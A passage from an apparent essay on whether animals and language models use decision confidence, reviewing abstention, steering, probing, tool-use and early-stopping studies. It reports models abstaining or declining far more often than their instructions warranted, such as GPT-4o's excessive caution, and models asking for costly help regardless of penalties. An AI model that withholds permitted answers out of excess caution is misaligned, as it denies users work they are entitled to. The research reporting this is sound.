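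The objection is right, and the requirement should be that a signal would affect behavior under suitable conditions. The monkey's signal counts because it would have affected the choice if the sure bet had been there. Harding's version already allows for this, since she attributes information to a pattern of activity across many inputs and does not expect performance to fall on inputs where the property is irrelevant.

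But the disposition has to belong to the system as it is now. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorized a foreign phrase by its sound. At first the memory does not help them understand or respond to anyone, but it will once they learn the language. Baker and colleagues conclude that requiring actual use makes it hard to describe states that matter for later learning. Similarly, engineers can often train a network to act on information that it currently ignores. If that possibility counted as use, nearly every decodable signal would qualify.

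The boundary between a signal that is usable and one that is in use is blurry. The rats in the odor task trained for six to eight weeks. If the training connected an existing signal to a new behavior, waiting, then the signal was only usable for waiting at the start and was in use by the end, with no clear moment when the use began.

### A signal used as something else

The mice that learned from uncertain patches are a harder case. Lak and colleagues found that their dopamine activity before the outcome followed predicted value, so an experimenter who knew the reward could have decoded confidence from it. But activating the dopamine neurons before the outcome did not change the mice's choices.

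If a signal must be used to count as confidence, this early dopamine signal does not qualify on present evidence. However, the researchers looked for effects on only a few behaviors and may have missed something that uses it.

The signal might also be unused only in this task. Lak and colleagues suggest that early dopamine could affect learning if the animal's own earlier action made the patch appear. The signal would then have a disposition to be used, which the reply to the last objection seems to accept. But it would be used as a prediction error, to strengthen whatever action had led to a better situation than the animal expected.

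Suppose the two sides are worth 2 and 1, so the mouse starts each trial expecting 1.5. If it chooses the more valuable side with a confidence of 0.55, the predicted value is 1.1 and the prediction error is −0.4. If it chooses the less valuable side with a confidence of 0.95, the predicted value is 0.95 and the prediction error is −0.55. The dopamine response should therefore be lower after the choice made with more confidence. A consumer that treated the response as confidence would rank the two choices in the wrong order, while one that treated it as a prediction error would respond correctly.

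The prefrontal signal raises a similar problem, even though it affects learning. In the model, learning subtracts predicted value from the reward, so it requires predicted value and not confidence alone. The orbitofrontal signal in the odor task could also reflect either confidence or predicted value, because the reward never varied. When researchers compare only easy and hard stimuli, a signal could also reflect difficulty.

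Showing that something uses a signal therefore doesn't show what it uses the signal as. Harding's requirement that other properties stay fixed addresses this problem directly, but it is hard to meet when the properties are as closely related as confidence and value. Finding several consumers of the signal can also help, because different consumers need different quantities.

Suppose one choice has a confidence of 0.9 and a possible reward of 1, and another has a confidence of 0.45 and a possible reward of 2. Both have a predicted value of 0.9, so an animal that could opt out for a sure 0.8 should answer in both cases. But if no reward comes, the first failure multiplies the odds that the rule has changed by 9, while the second multiplies them by 0.82, which is slight evidence against a change. An animal that treated the two failures alike would be using predicted value where it needed confidence.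 If it treated them correctly, and its response changed when experimenters altered the signal, we would have good reason to call the signal confidence.

### Thermostats

A test based on use may seem too easy to pass. A thermostat uses its temperature reading to switch on the heating, but few people would say it has a mind. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) discusses a similar problem with thermometers. A rock can carry information about temperature just as a thermometer does, but the thermometer has the function of representing it. The paper also discusses whether the thermometer represents temperature in itself or only for someone who reads it.

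An ordinary thermostat does not meet the requirement, because its reading is about the room's temperature. Decision confidence is about whether a choice is correct, and no signal in the thermostat carries that information to something that uses it.

An engineer could easily build one that did. Suppose a thermostat switches on the heating when the room is below 18 degrees, and its readings have one degree of noise. If cold and warm rooms are about equally common, a reading of 17.9 gives it a 54% chance of being right to switch on, and a reading of 15 gives it a 99.9% chance. The engineer could make it take a second reading whenever the first was within half a degree of 18. The first reading's distance from 18 would then be decodable and predictive, and scrambling that distance would change which readings it rechecked without changing its first decision.

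I think such a device has decision confidence in the narrow sense, because it has a signal about whether its decision is correct and acts on that signal. It would be excluded if we required a general system of beliefs, as HOT-3 does, or the many flexible uses that animals make of confidence, but these are requirements for a richer kind of mind. People who find it absurd to call the thermostat confident may be thinking of a feeling of sureness, or of an understanding that one could be mistaken.

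### Self-representation and experience

Use does not establish either of those. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that, under higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. A rat could use a confidence signal without any such self-representation. The signal might indicate that water is likely at this port, while nothing in the rat's brain represents that the rat has judged an odor well.

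The animal research makes this a real possibility, since neither the animal in Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues' model nor the ideal learner in Drugowitsch and colleagues' has to monitor its own decisions. Masset and colleagues found neurons that respond to confidence in decisions about both smells and sounds, which fits self-monitoring better than a signal tied to one sense would. But a general forecast of reward could also draw on both senses.

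Use is even weaker evidence that a signal is consciously experienced. People with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision in part of their visual field, can respond to things they say they can't see. Baker and colleagues use them to show that a representation can shape behavior without being conscious. Higher-order theories have their own problems, including a possible regress. Critics ask whether a thought that makes a perception conscious must itself be conscious and, if so, what makes it conscious.

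This objection limits what we can infer from a signal's use, but it isn't an argument against requiring use for decision confidence, because decision confidence is defined without reference to self-representation or experience.

### Necessary, but not sufficient

Requiring use is most convincing as a necessary condition for calling a *system* confident. People say that a rat is sure of its choice in order to explain its behavior, and a signal that can't affect that behavior can't explain it. The condition is less convincing as a general rule about scientific language. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have good reasons to study information that nothing yet uses, for example when building a device that reads a person's intended movements. Researchers can avoid the dispute by calling an unused signal "information about accuracy."

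Use is not sufficient, because a signal can affect the right behavior without representing confidence. A stroke, for example, could change how a frog catches prey without representing anything about the prey. At a minimum, the signal should also vary with the chance that a particular choice is right, even when the stimulus and reward stay the same. Whatever uses the signal should also treat it as that chance, so that raising the signal makes the system act as it would if it were more confident.

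Whether anything uses a signal can also depend on what counts as part of the system. For example, a company might train a probe to read a language model's activity and withhold any answer the probe scores as doubtful. The model and probe together use the signal to decide when to answer, but the model alone may do nothing with it. To test whether the model itself uses the signal, an experimenter has to remove the probe, change the activity it read, and see whether the model then differs in when it answers or declines.

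## Whether language models use confidence when they answer or abstain

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts them one at a time. It represents each token in its input as a list of thousands of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers, each of which adds something to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. From the last list, the model computes a score z for every token it could produce next, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

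p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The model then outputs the most probable token, or draws one at random according to these probabilities.

A probe can often find some combination of a model's thousands of activations that correlates with correct answers. But later layers may ignore that combination or respond to it for an unrelated reason, so the probe does not show that the model uses it as confidence. The probability of the chosen answer is not enough evidence by itself either, because every model uses it to pick an answer, which is the first-order decision. The open question is whether it also affects a further decision, such as whether to answer at all.

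### A thousand questions, with and without a way out

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an effect using 1,000 four-option factual questions. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options included Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Alibaba's Qwen 80B.

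In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded two measures of confidence. One was calibrated confidence, the probability the model gave its chosen option, corrected for overconfidence. To make the correction, they divided the options' scores by a constant called the temperature, fitted on a separate set of 1,000 questions. If four options score 12, 4, 2 and 2, the raw probability of the top option is 99.96%. GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1 lowers it to 76%, and the same option stays on top.

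To measure verbal confidence, the researchers showed the model the question and its own answer in a separate run. The model then rated the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining. In the prompt, the researchers warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the others correctly.

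This gain in accuracy is small given how often GPT-4o abstained. If it would otherwise have scored as it did in Phase 1, it abstained on about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and about 53% of those it would have got right.

Calibrated confidence from Phase 1 still predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline. The researchers modeled the probability of abstaining as

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β_C × C)))

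where C is calibrated confidence and the β terms are fitted constants. Near the middle of the curve, an extra 0.1 of confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as those of three alternatives. These were the difficulty of the question, how well it matched text retrieved from Wikipedia, and its wording and topic.

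Two of the alternatives were weak comparisons for confidence. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, which then scored zero, and the measure of wording and topic kept only 23% of the variation between questions. One strength of the design is that the confidence came from a run with no option to abstain, so an intention to abstain can't have influenced it.

The curve also gives an implicit threshold, the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's threshold at about 77%, using a version of their statistical model that includes difficulty. That estimate is uncertain, because the version with confidence alone gives a threshold of 56% (β₀ is 2.75 and β_C is −4.87, so the threshold is 2.75/4.87). Difficulty barely improved the fit, so including it should not have moved the threshold that far.

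The table shows results for all four models. The last two columns give the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Abstained when allowed | Implicit threshold | Calibrated confidence | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
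| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta, but dropped it because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Leaving it out of the statistical analysis was sensible, since 40 abstentions would provide little information, but it means the paper's claim about all models covers only those that abstained fairly often. A test of use should be able to identify a model that has a decodable confidence signal but answers anyway, and Llama may be such a model.

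### Steering Gemma toward and away from an answer

Phase 2 shows a correlation, which could arise even if the models don't use confidence. For example, an unfamiliar name in a question might both lower the probability of the best answer and trigger an abstention. To test for causation, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, the only one of the four models that they ran themselves.

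They built a steering vector from questions that Gemma had answered correctly in Phase 2. For each one, they calculated the margin

m = (highest confidence in a real answer) − (confidence in abstaining)

They took 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, averaged Gemma's activity in each group at the last token before the answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, v, points from hesitation toward answering. On 500 other questions, they added it to the residual stream r at a single layer:

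r ← r + αv

A positive α should make Gemma more confident and a negative α less confident.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest negative steering and 7.0% with the strongest positive steering. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% with the strongest negative steering to 53.7% with the strongest positive steering, as one would expect if Gemma was becoming less selective. With the strongest positive steering, it answered 93% of the questions about as accurately as in Phase 1, so the steering doesn't seem to have damaged its answers much.

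The researchers then estimated how much of the steering's effect came from changing Gemma's confidence and how much came from changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They measured the change in confidence as the shift in the margin, and the change in the rule as the difference in how likely Gemma was to abstain when its confidence in its best answer was the same. They attributed 67% of the effect to the change in confidence and 26% to the change in the rule. When they controlled for the difficulty of the questions, the share attributed to confidence was 71%.

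### Telling a model when to abstain

In Phase 4, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the models' activity. They told each model to estimate its confidence silently, answer if it was above a threshold T, and otherwise abstain. Abstaining in this phase meant asking an all-knowing model for help. They varied T from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and its calibrated confidence from Phase 1 had about as much influence on abstention as the threshold did. But it didn't follow the instruction exactly. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

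T₅₀ = 1.80 × C − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this comes to 46%. A model that followed the instruction would answer at any threshold below 80%, so GPT-4o was far too cautious here. DeepSeek came closest to the instruction, with a T₅₀ of about 76% at the same confidence.

The original wording had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about a third at higher thresholds. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. With this prompt, both the threshold and confidence predicted abstention.

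Choosing the prompt this way guarantees that the threshold has some effect, so that effect isn't independent evidence that Gemma can follow such a rule. The effect of confidence is more informative because the choice of prompt doesn't guarantee it. A prompt could produce 100% abstention at the top threshold without making Gemma decline low-confidence questions first. But whether Gemma acts on its confidence seems to depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

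### Did the steering change confidence or the decision?

The steering experiment is the main evidence for the causal grade of use, but its vector has a weakness. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. A vector that separates large margins from small ones therefore points away from abstaining by construction. The vector came from 50 questions that Gemma had answered, which avoids contrasting answers directly with abstentions. But in the small-margin group, the average confidence was 0.29 for the best answer and 0.27 for abstaining, so Gemma had come close to abstaining on many of those questions.

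The same problem affects the estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifted confidence. Shifted confidence is measured as the change in the margin, and the sign of the margin determines whether Gemma abstains, so it is unsurprising that this measure accounts for most of the effect.

A direct push toward abstaining would also look like a loss of confidence, because the five probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose that without steering, the best answer has a probability of 0.37, the other three share 0.38, and abstaining has 0.25, which is close to Gemma's averages. If steering only triples the weight of the abstention token, abstaining rises to 0.50 and the best answer falls to 0.25. The researchers' measure would record a large shift in confidence. But the best answer still has 49% of the probability that goes to real answers, so Gemma's relative confidence in the four answers has not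 changed.

One could check for this by leaving out the abstention option's probability and rescaling the other four to add up to 1. Kumaran and colleagues did this when they compared Phases 1 and 2, but their measure of shifted confidence uses the unrescaled probabilities.

They defend the choice of vector by arguing that steering vectors should come from the context in which they are applied, and that activity from Phase 2 contains the confidence Gemma is using to decide. They also point out that steering worked best at layer 31, about halfway through the network, which suggests that it acts on something upstream of the output. But a plan to abstain could also form halfway through the network.

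The researchers' own results from Phase 4 strengthen the worry. Once GPT-4o had a threshold and the option to abstain, its confidence in the real answers almost completely determined whether it abstained, and the threshold explained little more. They conclude that this confidence already included the decision whether to abstain, so they use confidence from Phase 1 instead. The same reasoning is a reason for caution about a vector built from Phase 2.

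The experiments on monkeys were ambiguous in a similar way. Silencing the pulvinar made monkeys choose the escape option more often, which could mean lower confidence or greater caution. In Gemma, a rough calculation suggests that steering changed the abstention rates for right and wrong answers by similar amounts. If Gemma would have answered 55.1% of the questions correctly, as in Phase 1, then without steering it declined about 24% of the questions it would have got right and 31% of those it would have got wrong. With the strongest negative steering, it declined about 64% and 70%, so it abstained far more often but was no better or worse at picking out its mistakes.

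One would expect this from adding the same vector on every question, whether the vector lowers confidence or raises caution. Harding's test, which erases the information instead of shifting it, would better distinguish the two.

It is also unclear whether a separate process uses the confidence signal. A rat chooses a port and then decides how long to stay there, whereas in Phase 2 abstaining is a fifth token that competes with the four answers in a single step. If no answer gets much probability, abstaining can win without any later process that reads how confident the model is. Steering shows that the outcome depends on internal activity, but it does not show that a separate process evaluates the choice after it is made.

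### A rating from a separate run

Kumaran and colleagues accept that their results on calibrated confidence are consistent with abstention depending only on the evidence that also picks the answer. They argue that more is involved because of how models give verbal confidence. To rate its answer, a model has to take that answer as input and evaluate it, which is different from reading off the probabilities that produced it.

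Verbal confidence predicted accuracy less well than calibrated confidence in all four models. GPT-4o's verbal confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time. But verbal confidence still improved predictions of abstention in every model, in both Phase 2 and Phase 4, even after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence, difficulty and wording. Calibrated confidence also improved predictions that already included verbal confidence. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.32 to 0.43, so they contain partly different information.

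The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's activity in Phase 1, just before it answered. The probes could predict both measures of confidence from the activity, and adding one measure did little to improve predictions of the other. The researchers suggest that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal state, with one part tied to producing the answer and another to evaluating it.

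This is a reasonable reply to the claim that abstention depends only on answer probabilities, but it is weaker as evidence that models evaluate their own answers and act on the result. The rating came from a separate run, so it can't have influenced the abstention. At most, both depend on a common state, which might be a judgment that the answer is doubtful or a general reluctance to commit on certain kinds of question.

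Another result makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. Gemma's activity before the answer predicted abstention well beyond what both measures of confidence could explain, but a probe trained to detect whether the answer was right added nothing to those measures. So the other influences on abstention don't seem to have included extra information about which answers were right.

Kumaran and colleagues draw on a distinction between first-order accounts, in which confidence comes from the same evidence as the choice, and second-order accounts, in which a partly separate process evaluates the choice. They write that their pattern is "consistent with, though does not by itself uniquely establish," a second-order interpretation. They also say that their two-stage diagram describes what the system computes, not how information flows inside the network.

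### Deciding later whether to stand by an answer

A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026), addresses part of the problem by separating the answer from the abstention. A model first answers a question with no mention of abstaining, and rates its confidence in a separate run. It then sees the question and its answer again, and chooses between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Like the rat, the model has already made a choice when it decides whether to stand by it.

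The study covers eight model configurations, including Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash preview. Four of the eight reason step by step before answering. The study extends the earlier work to newer models, but it isn't an independent replication because both have the same lead researcher.

Every configuration declined its wrong answers more often than its right ones on every set of questions, by 3 to 26 percentage points. On the factual questions, for example, GPT-4o declined 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones. A more neutral prompt roughly halved how often it abstained, but it still declined wrong answers more often.

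Kumaran then compared how well each measure of confidence predicted abstention with how well it predicted accuracy, using the 0.5-to-1 score from the table. Verbal confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted accuracy, by 0.16 on average. Calibrated confidence showed no reliable difference.

A gap like this could arise even if verbal confidence were a perfectly good estimate of being right. Suppose a model commits to every answer that it rates above 0.7. Its ratings then predict its decisions perfectly, but they can't predict accuracy perfectly, because one in ten answers rated 0.9 should be wrong. For the models that don't reason first, Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that calibrated confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention (a median score of 0.64) but not accuracy (0.49). This suggests that verbal confidence carries some information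 about whether a model will stand by its answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

A confidence rating that tracks the truth badly can still be an estimate of correctness. The rat with a misplaced boundary was sure of its wrong choices, but its confidence was still about whether it had chosen correctly. Similarly, a language model with mistaken beliefs about what it knows could produce ratings that guide its behavior but track the truth badly. Kumaran makes the related point that a subjective estimate doesn't have to be well calibrated to count as confidence, and calls verbal confidence a "behaviour-facing" signal.

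Probes on Gemma 4 gave similar results. A probe on activity immediately after the answer scored 0.94 at predicting whether Gemma would later commit or abstain, although the text up to that point had not mentioned abstaining. A probe for accuracy scored only 0.66, and the two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activity. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the scores were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for accuracy, so most of the signal appears only after that point.

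This resembles Kiani and Shadlen's recordings, in which firing predicted, before the sure target appeared, whether a monkey would opt out. But the signal in Gemma was less graded: questions fell into two clusters along the direction that predicted the decision. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma abstained. The signal therefore looks more like a decision already made than a degree of confidence that has yet to be used.

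The follow-up also includes a steering experiment that does not use the margin. Kumaran compared Gemma 4's activity after answers it had rated highly and answers it had rated poorly, then removed the part of the difference that overlapped with calibrated confidence. Neither step involved an option to abstain. Steering Gemma toward low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often in the later decision. Steering it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already seldom abstained. Steering with a vector specific to calibrated confidence also changed how often it abstained.

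This is better evidence of use than the original steering experiment, because the vector comes from one task and changes behavior in another. Three things limit it:

- **The model hardly separates right from wrong.** On these questions, Gemma 4 declined 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, the smallest difference in the study. A signal that controls its abstentions need not have much to do with being right.
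- **The change came late.** Kumaran took the vector from activity just after the answer but added it at the final token, where Gemma chooses between committing and abstaining. A vector that simply favors "abstain" would have the same effect there. Changing the activity just after the answer, and leaving later steps to pick it up, would test whether the decision reads that state.
- **Only one model got this test.** In Gemma 3, the vectors for verbal and calibrated confidence were too similar to separate, and nobody steered the reasoning models.

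The follow-up separates the abstention from the answer, which the original experiment did not. The signal it shows in use is a readiness to stand by an answer, and that readiness is only weakly linked to the chance of being right, at least in Gemma 4.

### Neurons that spread out the probabilities

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described two kinds of neuron that affect a model's confidence by changing how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy measures this spread and is low when one token has nearly all the probability. They studied small, now outdated models such as GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M.

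Entropy neurons work indirectly, through layer normalization, which rescales a model's activity to a standard size before the model computes its scores. An entropy neuron adds activity that has little direct effect on any token's score. Because the total size is fixed, the rescaling shrinks the rest of the activity, so the scores move closer together and the probabilities spread out.

Token frequency neurons shift a model's next-token probabilities toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. When a model is less confident, its probabilities tend to be closer to those frequencies, much as a person who doesn't know the next word might guess a common one.

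Removing these neurons' activity changes the model's predictions, so they have causal effects. But they are a poor candidate for a mechanism that uses decision confidence, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor never changes which one is highest. Halving the scores of 12, 4, 2 and 2 in the earlier example lowers the top probability from 99.96% to 97%, but the same option remains the most probable. A model that always outputs its most probable token could not switch from answering to abstaining this way. These neurons also affect confidence about the next token, which may be a choice between "the" and "a", rather than confidence that a completed answer is correct.

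### Recognizing a name

A mechanism closer to abstention involves recognizing who or what a question is about. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Some directions were active when the model recognized an athlete or a movie, and others when it did not.

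Changing activity along these directions altered how often a chat model refused to answer. It also disrupted the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a person or thing forward to where the model answers. The researchers had found the directions in the base model, before its training as a chat assistant, and they suggest that this later training repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, the model learned to use a signal it already had, as the rats did with their confidence when they learned to wait.

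In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the model declines to answer by default when someone asks about a person, but features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. When a name is familiar but the model lacks the relevant fact, the suppression can lead it to give a false answer.

This is strong evidence that an internal signal about knowledge affects refusals. But the model recognizes a name before it has an answer to be confident in. This is more like an ape remembering whether it saw food go into a tube than a rat judging whether it picked the right port. A model that answers because it recognizes a famous athlete's name could get the birthplace right and the debut year wrong. To count as decision confidence, the signal would have to differ between those two answers, even though the name is the same.

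### Handing the question to someone else

All the abstention experiments depend on prompts that tell a model when to decline, and several also rely on the model's own confidence ratings. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman tested whether models act on their confidence without asking them to report it.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. If it uses its confidence, it should keep the questions it is likely to get right. Ackerman had already recorded the model's token probabilities and accuracy on the same questions, so he could check whether it delegated more when it had been uncertain. Most of the models he tested did so to some extent, even after he controlled for surface features of the questions. His Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered and use that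 to change its response. Several models did better than he could easily explain without that ability.

He describes the abilities as limited and dependent on context. The delegation result is also predictive, not causal, because he observed the models' uncertainty without changing it. But it extends the evidence to another kind of decision. In Phase 2 of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, a model that abstained gave up on the question. In Phase 4 it asked for help instead, but the instructions specified how doubtful it had to be before asking. A model in the Delegate Game has to consider whether its teammate would do better. As with taking a second look, the right choice depends on how useful the help would be as well as on how doubtful the answer is.

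## How language models' confidence is used in searching and training

Searching for information, like handing a question to a teammate, is worth doing if the likely improvement justifies the time and resources it takes. Some language models decide when to search themselves. In other systems, an ordinary program makes that decision from the model's token probabilities. A training algorithm can also use the model's confidence to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The network, the surrounding software or the training procedure can therefore use a confidence signal.

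### Software that searches when a model is unsure

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, an early program of this kind. The model drafts its next sentence, and the program checks the probability of every token. If all of them reach a threshold θ, the program keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it searches for relevant documents and has the model write the sentence again with those documents in its context.

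Suppose the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" (he went to the University of Delaware) and gives the university's name a low probability. Searching for the whole sentence might return pages about the wrong university, so the program can leave the low-probability words out of its query. Confidence then affects both whether the program searches and what it searches for.

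Jiang and colleagues also tried having the model write its own search commands, but thought these might be unreliable.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On 500 trivia questions, the model got 63.6% right without searching and 61.0% when it always searched, since irrelevant documents can mislead it. When a program decided whether to search based on the average entropy of the answer's tokens, the model got 65.0% right with 0.30 searches per question. On a harder set, SQuAD, the model got 17.6% right without searching, 31.2% when it always searched, and 31.4% when the same program decided, with 0.95 searches per question.

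The program therefore avoided most searches when the model already knew many of the answers, and very few when it didn't. Its gain in accuracy was small, from 63.6% to 65.0%, or seven more trivia questions right. The program in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) decides whether to search by using features of the question instead of a confidence signal.

### Models that decide for themselves

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models call tools when they need them. They gave four small models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions from the TruthfulQA dataset. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The models' decisions did not match this measure on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8%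 of the factual questions.

These percentages don't show whether the models were more likely to call a tool when they needed one. The researchers' counts give the rates:

| Model | Arithmetic, tool needed | Arithmetic, not needed | Factual, tool needed | Factual, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
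| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model called the tool more often when it needed it. Its decisions therefore tended to follow need, though often weakly. Need also differs from doubt, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer needs the tool, but its confidence doesn't reflect that need.

Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to read from a model's activity whether it needed a tool, and another to read whether it was about to call one. Both probes were often accurate, but just before the output they relied on nearly unrelated directions. The researchers conclude that models often detect that they need a tool but don't call one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, draw a similar conclusion from probes on six models. These probes scored 0.89–0.96 at telling tasks that needed a tool from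 tasks that did not, where 0.5 is chance.

Saying that the models "know" goes beyond this evidence. The researchers trained the probes on examples of the model's successes and failures, so a probe could learn that problems with huge numbers tend to go wrong, even if the model never estimates its own chance of success. Cheng and colleagues point out that an arithmetic problem's difficulty is visible in the expression itself, and their probes did less well on factual questions. Sun and colleagues' probes still scored at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, which makes this explanation less likely, but each level mixed 15 kinds of task. Even if the explanation is wrong, a probe's success shows only that need can be decoded.

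Another reason for unnecessary calls is that, when using a calculator has no penalty, it makes sense to check even an answer that is probably right. When Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive, the models made 0.55 fewer calls per task on easy tasks, but also 0.35 fewer on hard ones, where accuracy fell by 11 percentage points.

Other studies also find that models' tool use only loosely matches their need for tools. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Qwen3 8B averages 2.2 tool calls on questions it answers correctly over 90% of the time without tools, yet often makes none on questions it almost always gets wrong. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, also makes some web searches that don't help and skips some that would.

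### When help has a price

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. A model could answer a question itself or use an expert's answer. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point, but the model lost a stated number of points for asking the expert. By the rule for taking another look, a model should ask only if the expert's accuracy exceeds its own confidence by more than this penalty. The researchers measured calibrated confidence in a separate run, as Kumaran and colleagues did for abstention.

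All seven models asked more often when they were less confident, even after the researchers accounted for the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking. But they hardly responded to how much asking would help or hurt their score. When there was no penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have raised the rate of asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 to a rise of 6. With the largest penalty, even a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer from the model, yet the models still asked between 21% and 94% of the time. In a wider test of 46 models, including some commercial ones, 28 had a rate of asking clearly above 5% at this penalty.

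The models were also bad at the calculation itself. Given only the accuracies and the penalty for asking as numbers, they picked the better action 59–69% of the time, whereas always picking the same action would have scored 50%. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped, but the researchers had turned it off. Confidence influences whether these models ask, but they don't weigh it properly against the penalty.

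In another experiment, a program applied the rule for eight models answering trivia questions, choosing between each model's answer and one from a larger model. The program earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models did when they decided for themselves when to ask. But a program that used one accuracy figure per model for every question did just as well. The gain came from weighing the drawbacks of asking against the benefits, and knowing which answers were doubtful added nothing. An improvement from a program that reads confidence therefore doesn't prove that the confidence signal was useful.

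### Stopping and voting by confidence

Confidence can also determine how long a model reasons. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, have a model solve the same problem many times, and a program combines the answers by voting. The program measures the model's confidence at each token i as

C_i = −(1/k) Σ_j log P_i(j)

where the sum is over the k most probable tokens. The minus sign makes this value high when the alternatives to the top token are very improbable. If k is 4 and the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the confidence is 3.46. If all four are 0.25, it is 1.39.

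The program averages these values over a moving window of 2,048 tokens. It lets the first 16 solutions finish and uses them to set a threshold, then stops any later solution as soon as its average falls below it. The program chooses the answer by a vote among the solutions that finish, with more confident ones counting for more. In the strict version, the threshold is high enough that only about one in ten of the first 16 would have passed.

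On a 2025 mathematics contest (AIME), the strict version generated 84.7% fewer tokens with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B than ordinary voting among 512 solutions did, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. On another contest (HMMT), it generated 76.2% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.0%.

The program sets a new threshold for each problem, comparing only attempts at the same problem, so its gains can't come from recognizing which problems are hard. The benefit depends mostly on discarding solutions. When the researchers kept all 512 solutions and weighted each vote by the solution's average confidence, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Discarding can also lower accuracy. In a test on finished solutions, keeping only the 10% with the most confident endings raised a smaller model's accuracy on HMMT from 69.6% to 83.9%, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from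 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues call confidence in wrong solutions a key limitation.

Models often keep checking an answer when their confidence in it is already high, which *ConCISE* (2025) tries to prevent. A separate detector estimates the model's confidence after its first answer and ends the reasoning once the estimate exceeds 0.5. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) uses changes in confidence during the reasoning to decide when to stop. If the detectors are right, a model can have a signal that its answer is good enough but make little use of it when deciding whether to stop.

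### Certainty as a reward

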